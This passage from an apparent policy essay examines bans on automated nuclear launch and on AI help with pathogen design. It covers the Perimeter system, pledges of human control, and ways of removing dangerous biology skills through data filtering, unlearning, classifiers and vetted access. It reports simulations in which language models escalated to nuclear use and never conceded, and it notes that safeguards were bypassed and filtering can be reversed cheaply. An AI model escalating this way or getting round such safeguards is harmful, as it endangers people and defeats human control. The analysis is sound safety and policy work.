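
Automation might also make nuclear threats more credible by reducing human control, as suggested by experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz that Payne (2026) cites in *AI Arms and Influence*. With less human control, there is less chance that a president will lose his nerve and fail to carry out the threat. But this works only if the other side knows about the automated system, and the one country known to have built something like it kept it secret.

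### Perimeter

The Soviet Union put a system called Perimeter on duty in 1985, when its leaders feared that new American missiles in West Germany could destroy their command posts within minutes. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, described it publicly in 1993. Much of the later detail comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, and from David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009). By their account it worked roughly like this:

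1. In a crisis, the Soviet leadership switched the system on, which gave permission in advance for a launch.
2. Sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory by measuring such things as ground shocks, light and radiation, while the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked.
3. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, a few duty officers in a deep bunker had the authority to launch.
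4. If they used it, command rockets carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads flew across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

People therefore acted twice, once to switch the system on and once in the bunker. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. It is less clear how much freedom the bunker officers had. They had trained to launch when certain conditions held, and they might have treated the decision as a formality or refused.

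In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter still existed and was in service. Russia has not explained how it works today, so the reassuring account of the role humans play in it covers only the 1980s design.

Some Soviet veterans defended Perimeter on the grounds that it made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who doubted a report of incoming missiles could switch the system on and wait, instead of firing at once for fear of losing the chance. This is probably the best argument for automating retaliation, but it applies equally well if officers in a bunker make the final decision, since a crew that decides only after the bombs have fallen adds very little delay.

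The United States dealt with the same fear using more people and less machinery. From the 1960s to 1991, some of its missiles carried transmitters for broadcasting launch orders, and for most of that period it kept a general in the air at all times in case an attack destroyed the command posts on the ground.

Perimeter gives the low-utility argument only mixed support. The Soviet Union spent heavily on automating most of the steps to retaliation, so it evidently saw some value in automation. But it apparently left the final decision to people, even while it feared a surprise attack. A ban on fully automated launch would forbid only the automation of that decision.

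### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two specialists in nuclear deterrence, published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons shorten the time between the United States detecting an attack and the warheads arriving, a problem they call attack-time compression, and that modernising the old command system will not restore the lost time. They saw drawbacks in alternatives such as striking first on intelligence of a coming attack, or basing American weapons close enough to rivals to shorten their warning too. They suggested that the country might need an AI-based system that could detect an attack, decide on the response and direct the forces, using "predetermined response decisions" that the president would make in advance.

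Luke O'Brien replied in the same magazine that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said he supported AI almost everywhere in the department but not in nuclear command and control. Lowther and McGiffin made their case again in 2024.

Lowther and McGiffin show that a president might not have time to respond before the warheads land, but not that the United States could not respond at all, since American submarines would still be at sea. They can answer that a submarine is useless if nobody is left to send it an order, and that command posts and transmitters are easier to find than submarines. That is a real weakness, but more transmitters, more aircraft and a better-protected line of succession would also help. An automated launch system would itself depend on sensors and communications that the attack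 might well destroy.

### Why submarines make a difference

The United States keeps more than half of its deployed nuclear warheads on submarines, and Britain and France each keep at least one missile submarine at sea at all times. Nobody has publicly shown a reliable way to find all the submarines at sea. A country with these submarines does not need to respond to an attack within minutes, or even on the same day.

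Britain prepares for the loss of its leaders with handwritten letters, which serve much the same purpose as Perimeter. Each new prime minister writes one to the commanders of the missile submarines, who open it only if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the government. The letter may tell them to retaliate, hold fire or use their own judgement.

Automation looks more attractive to a state whose nuclear forces might not survive an attack. China long relied on a small number of land-based missiles, and the Pentagon believes China is moving towards being able to launch them on warning of an attack. Russia has missile submarines but keeps much of its force on land. North Korea is the clearest case. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command and control. The law does not mention a machine, and officers with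 standing orders could carry it out. But a dictator may not want to give his generals that authority in peacetime, and a machine would let him threaten retaliation without sharing it.

The United States, Britain and France gain close to nothing by keeping automated launch (U in the earlier inequality), while North Korea, and perhaps Russia and China, gain more. The objection that a launch ban would change nothing is therefore strongest for the three Western powers, whose signatures would be useful mainly if they led the others to sign.

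How much states gain from automated launch could also change. If better sensors and AI analysis made submarines much easier to find, states that now feel secure would be tempted to automate launch too.

### What could go wrong

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning satellite indicated five American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because he did not expect a real attack to begin with so few missiles. The sensors had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Three years earlier a failed computer chip made American displays show hundreds, then thousands, of incoming missiles that did not exist, and bomber crews started their engines.

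Such errors matter because real surprise attacks are so rare. Let a be the chance of a real attack in a given year and f the chance of a convincing false alarm. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then roughly

a / (a + f)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack (a) is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a false alarm (f) is 1 in 100. Only about 1 per cent of alarms would be genuine, so a machine that fired at every alarm would almost always be starting a war. If better sensors cut false alarms tenfold, the figure would still be only 9 per cent. That share would rise sharply in a severe crisis, when an attack is more likely, so it makes sense to leave a system like Perimeter switched off in peacetime. But crises also produce more misleading signals, because both sides are moving forces and raising alerts.

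AI could reduce f by combining data from many sensors, but there is little real data on which to train or test a model for nuclear command, as Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in an analysis for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. A system that does well in exercises may still fail in a war. An enemy might also corrupt the training data so that the model ignores certain threats, and nobody would notice until a crisis. These are reasons to keep a person in charge, but Mennesson and Harjani add that operators under pressure may rely too heavily on a recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's opinion. Petrov helped in 1983 because he had grounds for doubting his screen, and an officer who had learned always to trust it would have been much less useful.

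Waiting for explosions avoids most false alarms, but it doesn't solve the problem of political control. A government still has to choose its response before it knows who attacked, why, or with how many weapons. A single explosion could be the work of terrorists or an accident with the country's own weapon. Even after a deliberate attack, the surviving leaders might want to answer with a few missiles or accept a ceasefire, and a system following instructions set before the attack could prevent either.

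A rival that learned of an automated launch system would have a reason to attack its sensors and communications. Analysts have proposed separate limits on using AI for such attacks. The rival might also automate its own launch decision to avoid being slower, which would leave both countries less time to discover a mistake.

### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how current language models behave in a nuclear crisis by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

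In every turn, both players first assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave the models only descriptions of these actions, not the numbers used for scoring. An accident rule sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew about the accident.

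At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened strategic nuclear strikes, meaning strikes on the enemy's homeland. Opponents backed down after a nuclear-level action only a quarter of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but he makes clear in the main text that it did not. Claude never reached that level, although it threatened strategic strikes in 64 per cent of its games.

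Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2. In games without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every match against the other models. In games that would end at a fixed turn, it used them every time and won six out of eight. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. This matters for automated launch because the main reason people give for wanting it is lack of time. However, the deadlines in the game were limits on the number of turns, and no model had to interpret a doubtful radar signal within minutes.

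The scoring is a more serious limit. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. A model that made a concession was likely to lose territory, and one that escalated could win outright without bearing the consequences of the war. Some of the models' aggression may therefore have been competent play. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, that the scenarios are a small sample and that newer models will soon replace these ones. The tournament also had no human players, though Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

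Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His results are more relevant to the advisory systems that armies are already trying out. They are weak evidence of what a purpose-built launch system would do, but a good reason not to assume that a model has learned the human horror of using nuclear weapons.

### What governments have promised

Since 2022 several governments have promised to keep people in charge, but they have not all promised the same thing.

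| Date | Who | What stays in human hands | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | Political control of its nuclear weapons | National policy |
| July 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Joint paper |
| October 2022 | United States | Actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | National policy |
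| September 2024 | States endorsing the Seoul summit's blueprint, without China | Much the same as in the joint paper | Non-binding text |
| November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Leaders' statement |
| December 2024 | US Congress | Human action in carrying out the president's decisions | Statement of policy in a statute |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Command, control and communications systems as a whole | Non-binding resolution |
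| November 2026 | United States, China | Major military actions | Spoken account by an American official |

The wording Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 is the narrowest, because a state could keep that promise while AI did everything up to the moment of decision. The three Western powers' 2022 wording goes further because it also covers "informing" the decision. A model that filtered the warning data before anyone saw it might break their promise even if the president gave the order himself. Whether it would depends on which actions count as critical, and none of the three has published a list.

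The American statute is weaker than it sounds because it states a policy without creating a penalty or cutting off money. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress said that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. A 2023 bill would have gone further by barring the government from spending money to launch nuclear weapons with an autonomous system outside meaningful human control, but the Congress sitting at the time did not pass it. Russia has not joined any of these promises.

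### Resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the subject, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

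In it, the Assembly demands that states maintain "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies affirming that systems that include AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asks them to voluntarily tell other governments how they put this into practice, so far as their security allows.

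The second paragraph is close to the narrow ban discussed in this section. The first is much broader. It covers every part of nuclear command and control, from warning satellites to radio links, and includes older kinds of automation. Mennesson and Harjani use "AI" for systems that learn from large amounts of data, not systems that follow rules written by programmers. Perimeter, as its builders described it, followed fixed rules. A version with no officers in the bunker would violate the first paragraph but might not violate the second, because it would contain no AI in this sense. A launch ban would work better if it forbade machines from giving the launch order, whatever kind of software they run.

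France, Britain and the United States had already promised in writing to maintain human control, and the resolution's preamble quotes the French and British version with approval. According to RSIS, the three states said they voted against the resolution because the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command systems. China gave a similar reason for abstaining. Russia said it was too early for the General Assembly to discuss the matter because the nuclear states had not yet done so among themselves. Pakistan thought the resolution left out risks beyond command systems and did not account for differences in how nuclear states run those systems and what they disclose.

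The Western complaint is factually fair. The resolution mentions benefits of AI only for disarmament, such as better verification, and not for command systems, where AI that spotted false alarms or network intruders could give a president more time and better information. The complaint is a reasonable objection to the first paragraph, but it does not justify letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, and neither do any of the reasons that RSIS reports.

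So the three governments probably objected to the resolution's wider reach over their command systems, not to the ban on machine launch. The vote does not prove this, because it covered the whole text. A separate vote on the second paragraph would have been much more informative. Delegations can request such votes, and often did that session, but the UN's account records only one vote on this resolution.

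The nuclear powers may have had other motives. Mennesson and Harjani think they wanted to guard against new expectations about their conduct, which even a non-binding resolution can create. The resolution's first paragraph never defines oversight, and on a mild reading it asks only that people supervise these systems, as they presumably already do. A government that objects even to that may be more concerned with who is writing the text than with its wording.

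The voting that day gives some support to this view. The Assembly also passed a general resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, and neither Britain nor France opposed it or abstained. They can evidently accept UN discussion of military AI when the subject is not their nuclear forces. The United States opposed both resolutions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's complaint about "a global governance regime", but the complaint was about the general resolution. This suggests that the United States disliked UN rules on AI of any kind and would perhaps have voted against a narrower nuclear text as well.

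Russia's vote is the most worrying for supporters of a launch ban. Russia has Perimeter and has made no public promise like those of the other large nuclear powers. Its stated objection was about timing, so its view of automated launch is unknown.

### The Shenzhen meetings

The understanding between Trump and Xi that Bessent described on television came from their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, after which the two held a summit with President Putin. Besides the point about human involvement, Bessent said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. (Bessent called it "SI", for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term.)

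Taken literally, this covers more than the Lima statement did, because a nuclear launch is one kind of major military action. It is also much vaguer. The Lima statement was in writing and named nuclear weapons, whereas the Shenzhen understanding exists only in Bessent's spoken account, and he did not define "involved" or "major". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both Bessent's account and that of the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported only that Xi had told Trump their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That wording could apply to civilian AI as easily as to weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week later that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

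The summit with Putin was a better opportunity, since it brought together the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers, including Russia, which owns Perimeter. Their joint declaration contains no commitment on AI. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, it repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises an undated dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

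Trump and Xi could have repeated the Lima wording without giving up any military advantage, but they did not. The second Trump administration may simply not have wanted to reissue a Biden statement. Still, the omission fits the low-utility argument poorly, because if low value were enough to produce a ban, this one should have been among the easiest to write down.

Other forums have not filled the gap. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*. On 4 December the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control of their weapons, and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according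 to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The dialogue on nuclear risks that the three leaders promised in Shenzhen is a more likely place for a written ban on machine launch, because it would put the question to Russia directly. Verifying the answer would be harder, since launch procedures are among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

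## Can a dangerous skill be removed from a general model?

The armed forces could comply with a ban on automated launch by never giving an AI model the authority to fire. They would not need to change the model itself.

A ban on AI help with pathogen design has to restrict the model or the service built around it, because the danger is in what the model can tell users or make for them. Vaccine researchers need much of the same knowledge, such as how a virus enters cells and which of its parts the immune system recognises. If AI developers can remove the dangerous knowledge and leave the rest, the collateral cost of a ban (C in the earlier inequality) is small. If they can't, a government that wants the ban must limit models that doctors and companies value, and the ban is no longer narrow.

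Developers can remove or restrict a dangerous skill at four points: the training data, the finished model, the service through which people use it, and the list of people who get access.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, so the most direct way to keep it ignorant of a subject is to remove text about that subject before training, which is called data filtering. In the fullest public test, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, some with text about dangerous biology and some without (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025). Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), which is small by current standards but large for a public experiment.

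Their filter first flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list of technical terms. For the strictest model, the researchers removed all the flagged documents, which made up about 8 per cent of the main collection and 9 per cent of the higher-quality text saved for the end of training. For a milder version, a second program judged the meaning of the flagged documents in the higher-quality text and kept about half of them. Running the second program took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, so filtering takes far less computation than training the model again if the filter turns out to be wrong.

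The researchers then gave the models a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 for random guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which a model never sees the possible answers side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense, and school and college biology.

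That last result is less reassuring for medicine than it looks. The researchers left virology and medical genetics out of their test of harmless biology because those subjects overlapped so much with the test of dangerous knowledge. This was sensible for the experiment, but a pathogen ban would do most of its unintended harm in those subjects. We don't know how much the filter would hinder a vaccine researcher, even though it doesn't seem to hinder a biology student.

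Anthropic tried a gentler filter on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that the model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. They call this a 33 per cent reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. At that setting, the model's performance did not fall significantly in chemistry, biology, prose, code or mathematics, but stricter settings began to reduce its performance in harmless chemistry and biology.

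Chen and colleagues also had trouble identifying which documents were dangerous. The program that best sorted artificial examples was too expensive to run on everything, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a cheaper program had flagged. The combination slightly raised the model's score on harmful questions. They suspect that real documents differ from the artificial ones, and that harm is too subtle to define in a short written instruction.

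Every filter makes mistakes, so developers must either leave in some dangerous text or remove some useful text, as *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) explains. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, lost less useful text by removing individual words and fragments instead of whole documents. Using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they tried to remove it while preserving the rest of biology, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model was as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents weakened the model less, to the level of an ordinary model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The fragment-filtered model scored around chance on medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology.

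The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger. But Rathi and Radford removed all of medicine, while a pathogen ban would have to remove only a small part of medicine and virology. Filtering may be less reliable for such a narrow ban, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that it seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

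Filtering training data holds up better than the alternatives after a model's weights are published, though not indefinitely. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards withstood. But filtering doesn't stop a model from using documents that the user supplies. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A person who can already find the right passage needs the model less, but may still want help understanding it.

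### Removing it afterwards

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a finished model. Developers adjust the model's parameters so that it handles dangerous subjects badly, while checking that it still handles harmless ones well. If unlearning worked, it would be by far the most convenient method for a government drafting a ban, because companies could apply it to existing models at far lower cost than training new ones.

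O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with circuit breaking, a related technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen subjects. Circuit breaking did about as well as filtering on ordinary tests and did equally little damage to the model's other abilities. But the scrambling wore off quickly when training resumed, even on harmless encyclopedia articles. The same training had no such effect on the filtered models. Organisations routinely train published models further on their own documents, so they could remove circuit breaking's protection by accident. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has learned it, because models do not store their skills in separate places.

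Circuit breaking's one advantage was that it stopped models from using dangerous passages supplied by the user. Combining it with filtering worked best overall, but no combination withstood every attack.

A newer method tries to store each sensitive subject in its own part of the model during training, so that it can be removed later. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a project of the company AE Studio with Anthropic, describes a model with a small added compartment for each such subject. When the training text is about virology, the virology compartment always learns from it, and the rest of the model learns from it only part of the time. Deleting the compartment afterwards removes much of what the model knows about virology. A single training run with four compartments (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming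 language) produced a model that its owner could set up in 16 ways by keeping or deleting each compartment.

Deleting a compartment worked about as well as filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In the main experiment, training one model gave the researchers the equivalent of five separately filtered models. The method also coped better with incomplete labelling. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the training text by subject, the model without its compartments predicted sensitive text as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training, compared with 85 per cent for conventional filtering.

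Even 60 per cent is a lot of ability to keep in a subject that was supposed to be removed. The measure probably exaggerates what is left, because much of predicting a virology paper is predicting ordinary English, but nobody tested whether the model could still help with a real task. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary and says that the company has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so. It also says that some dangerous skills might be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

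### Filters on requests and answers

Most leading companies keep their models on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet, which lets the companies add checks. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they run classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. The model keeps all its knowledge, so the honest users who lose out are those whose questions look suspicious. These protections fail once the model's weights are published, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the classifiers.

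A government can help set such a filter without revealing classified information. Anthropic developed a classifier for nuclear topics with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The agency could not share classified information and the company had to protect its users' data, so they used hundreds of artificial prompts, some worrying and some harmless. The agency confirmed that the classifier had sorted them correctly.

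Events in June 2026 gave a better idea of the drawbacks of filters. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, then its most powerful model for general use. According to Fortune (2026), the service sends certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead of Fable 5. A biologist whose innocent question triggers the filter still gets an answer, but a weaker one.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The company said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it believes officials had learned of a way to get past the safeguards and find software flaws. It argues that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It also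 admits that many users already thought the safeguards too broad, and that probably no company can yet block every such trick.

*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that access returned after about two weeks. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. According to SecurityBrief US, the company said the classifier blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but warned that it would also interrupt more routine coding.

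This dispute was about cybersecurity, and the public account of the government's reasons comes largely from the company that objected to them. Still, it gives a fair idea of how a ban on one skill could do wider harm. Officials worried about a single ability, the filter meant to block it didn't always work, and hundreds of millions of people lost access to the whole model. A treaty that tolerated no filter failures would permanently put every developer in that position. A workable ban would have to specify how much failure it accepts, much as the negotiators of the laser protocol accepted accidental blinding.

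### Keeping the skill for vetted users

Companies can also limit a skill to users they have vetted. By June, about 200 firms had access to Mythos 5 through an invitation-only programme for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI took a similar approach in September 2026 with its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The company announced that the version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

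Most users of Astra therefore cannot access a skill that the model still has. The company can give access to anyone it chooses, and a thief who copied the weights would also get the skill.

Supporters see vetted access as the way to avoid choosing between safety and usefulness. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes giving specialised knowledge only to verified users, but it leaves open how to verify them. In biology, a university or hospital could vouch for its staff. People without such backing would find it harder to get access, including students, small companies and scientists in countries that the provider knows little about.

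O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep dangerous knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. This relies on the main weakness of filtering, which is that a filtered model can still use documents that someone gives it. The model itself would not contain the dangerous knowledge, so a thief would have to steal the database too.

Vetting does more to keep a skill from private users than from states, because each government would decide whom to trust and would trust its own military laboratories.

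### Biological design tools

Scientists usually publish biological design tools for anyone to download, so developers can't rely on a hosted service to filter requests and outputs. The obvious alternative is to remove dangerous data before training.

The best-known example is Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from across the living world. According to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and humans out of the training data but kept bacteriophages, or phages, which infect bacteria. Smithsonian Magazine reports that they did this to prevent the model from designing viruses that could infect people, animals, plants or fungi.

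The phages that remained were enough for the experiment that prompted the calls for new rules that Lewis dismissed. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, published in *Science* in August 2026, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) started from a well-studied phage called ΦX174 and used genome models to design complete new viruses. Laboratory tests yielded 16 that worked. King and colleagues describe this as the first such design of complete phage genomes. One of the new phages used a protein from a distant relative to pack its DNA, so the models did more than make small changes to the original.

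Doctors have good reasons to want a model that can propose working phages. Phages can kill bacteria that antibiotics no longer can, but according to BMJ Group's *Developments in AI designed viruses demonstrate why such research must be done*, bacteria can become resistant to a phage suddenly and completely. Researchers therefore need a constant supply of new phages, which such a model could provide.

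The same method produces both the benefit and the hazard. A model learns which genomes work from its training examples, and the choice of examples is the main thing that keeps a model that designs phages from designing human viruses. Tom Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, biosecurity specialists at Johns Hopkins University, made this point in a comment on the study. According to Scientific American, they called the exclusion "commendable" but said that further training on pathogen data could partly get around it. They described how easy that would be, and how much ability it would restore, as open questions. They want oversight that lets the benefits develop.

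The hazard is probably not immediate. Tom Ellis, a genome engineer at Imperial College London, told Al Jazeera that this phage genome is the smallest and easiest to design and make. The Covid virus's genome is six times longer, and he expects the difficulty to rise steeply with length.

In October, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) partly answered Inglesby and Hanke's questions in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained a different kind of model, one that learns from proteins, at sizes of up to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They tested how well each version could fill in missing parts of a protein, predict the effect of mutations and predict which parts of a folded protein touch.

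The filter worked as intended. Making an unfiltered model larger improved its predictions about mutations in both viral and other proteins. The filtered model got 99 per cent of that improvement on other proteins but only 36 per cent on viral ones. A narrow filter also caused much of the loss of viral skill that a broad one did. The broad filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, while the narrow one removed only those from viruses that infect humans. In a middle-sized model, the broad filter discarded 42 times as many entries but caused only about 1.6 times as much loss of viral skill.

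The loss was uneven, however. There was only one family of viruses for which the researchers could be confident that the largest model's predictions about mutations had got worse. Further training on the missing proteins also restored nearly all the lost ability, for less than $80 in computing time even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much bigger models, but design tools tend to be small.

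The filter removes some of the model's ability to predict how a virus might mutate, which vaccine designers use to prepare for the next variant. They would disagree with Maiwald and colleagues, who count the filter's side effects as small because the model remained good at non-viral proteins. The study is also limited to one family of models, with one training run for each version, and its tests measure skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

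Models that had not seen a particular family of viruses mostly failed to work out its proteins from those of other families. If a tool needs the right data to gain a dangerous skill, governments may do better to control the most sensitive data than the tool itself. Such controls would do little about the many sequences already public, but they could matter for new experimental results.

### When anyone can download the model

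Service filters and vetted access work only while a model's weights stay private, and models with published weights are never far behind the leading ones. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues put the lag at six to twelve months. Maiwald and colleagues now write that open models spread the dual-use abilities of leading models within a few months of the leading models' release.

A ban that applied only to commercial services would therefore mostly delay access to the skill. Anthropic was restricting Fable 5's answers on biology in June 2026. On the older and slower estimate, published models of similar ability would appear between December 2026 and June 2027, before the American rules on screening DNA orders take full effect in October 2027. Published models could lag further behind in biology than in general ability, but a government would be unwise to count on that.

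To last longer, a ban would have to bind developers before they publish their models, since nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Filtering the training data is the natural requirement, and a modest one, because at least one company already does it. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complained in the same article that the big companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

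Filtering would not make publication safe. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable text and knowledge of how to train a model could reverse the filtering in O'Brien's 6.9-billion-parameter model for less than $100 in computing time. Those requirements would stop some of the novices in the Active Site trial, who struggled to choose between the methods a chatbot offered, but would hardly slow a state laboratory. If governments decided that filtering was too weak, the remaining option would be to forbid publication of any model above a certain level of biological skill. Scientists would then lose open tools they use every day, and companies could no longer run and adapt such models on their own computers, usually for purposes unrelated to disease.

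## Can rivals check that a narrow ban is kept?

A government can punish a company on its own territory for publishing a dangerous model. It has no such power over a company or an army in a rival country, and before it can respond, it has to find out whether anyone there is breaking the ban. States could in principle check by letting each other's inspectors in, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspectors would see more than they need to check compliance.

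### What inspectors give away

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. The first state can keep its sites closed, leaving its rival to rely on satellites and spies, or open them to inspectors, which makes cheating easier to detect. But inspectors may also learn how to attack a base, or how weak the forces there are. A deal therefore requires that the watching state see enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces (the security requirement). If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the states make no deal.

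How much the watching state needs to see depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Suppose that a secret effort to arm costs k in each period and produces the weapon with probability λ. If the effort has not yet succeeded, the rival notices it with probability τ. Let G be the cheater's gain from having the weapon, compared with its position after the rival has caught it. Let S be the most the rival can offer for compliance, which comes from the arms race or war that both sides avoid. Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, the state complies when

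[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected profit from cheating. With invented values of λ = 0.1, k = 1 and S = 10, a gain of 80 requires a two-in-three chance of detection, a gain of 50 requires a one-in-three chance, and a gain of 20 requires no monitoring.

A low gain makes a ban less tempting to break, but the gain can also be too low for a ban to be useful. Coe and Vaynman set aside the case in which a state would not arm even without a deal, because no deal is then necessary. With these numbers, that happens at gains below about 10, where the redundancy objection applies. A ban is both useful and safe without inspectors only when the gain is between 10 and 20, because a state would then adopt the use if there were no ban but would not break a ban to get it.

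The model also assumes that everyone learns of the new weapon as soon as it exists. This assumption fits battleships better than software, because a state might automate its nuclear launch without anyone noticing. The Soviet Union hid its Perimeter launch system for years.

The two requirements conflicted in Iraq. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections that took place never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because it feared exposing their weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited only the largest warships, which foreign spies could count.

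Coe and Vaynman calculate that some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying. So a negotiator should consider what other secrets inspectors could discover near the forbidden activity, as well as how badly the other side wants to cheat.

### Placing the two AI uses

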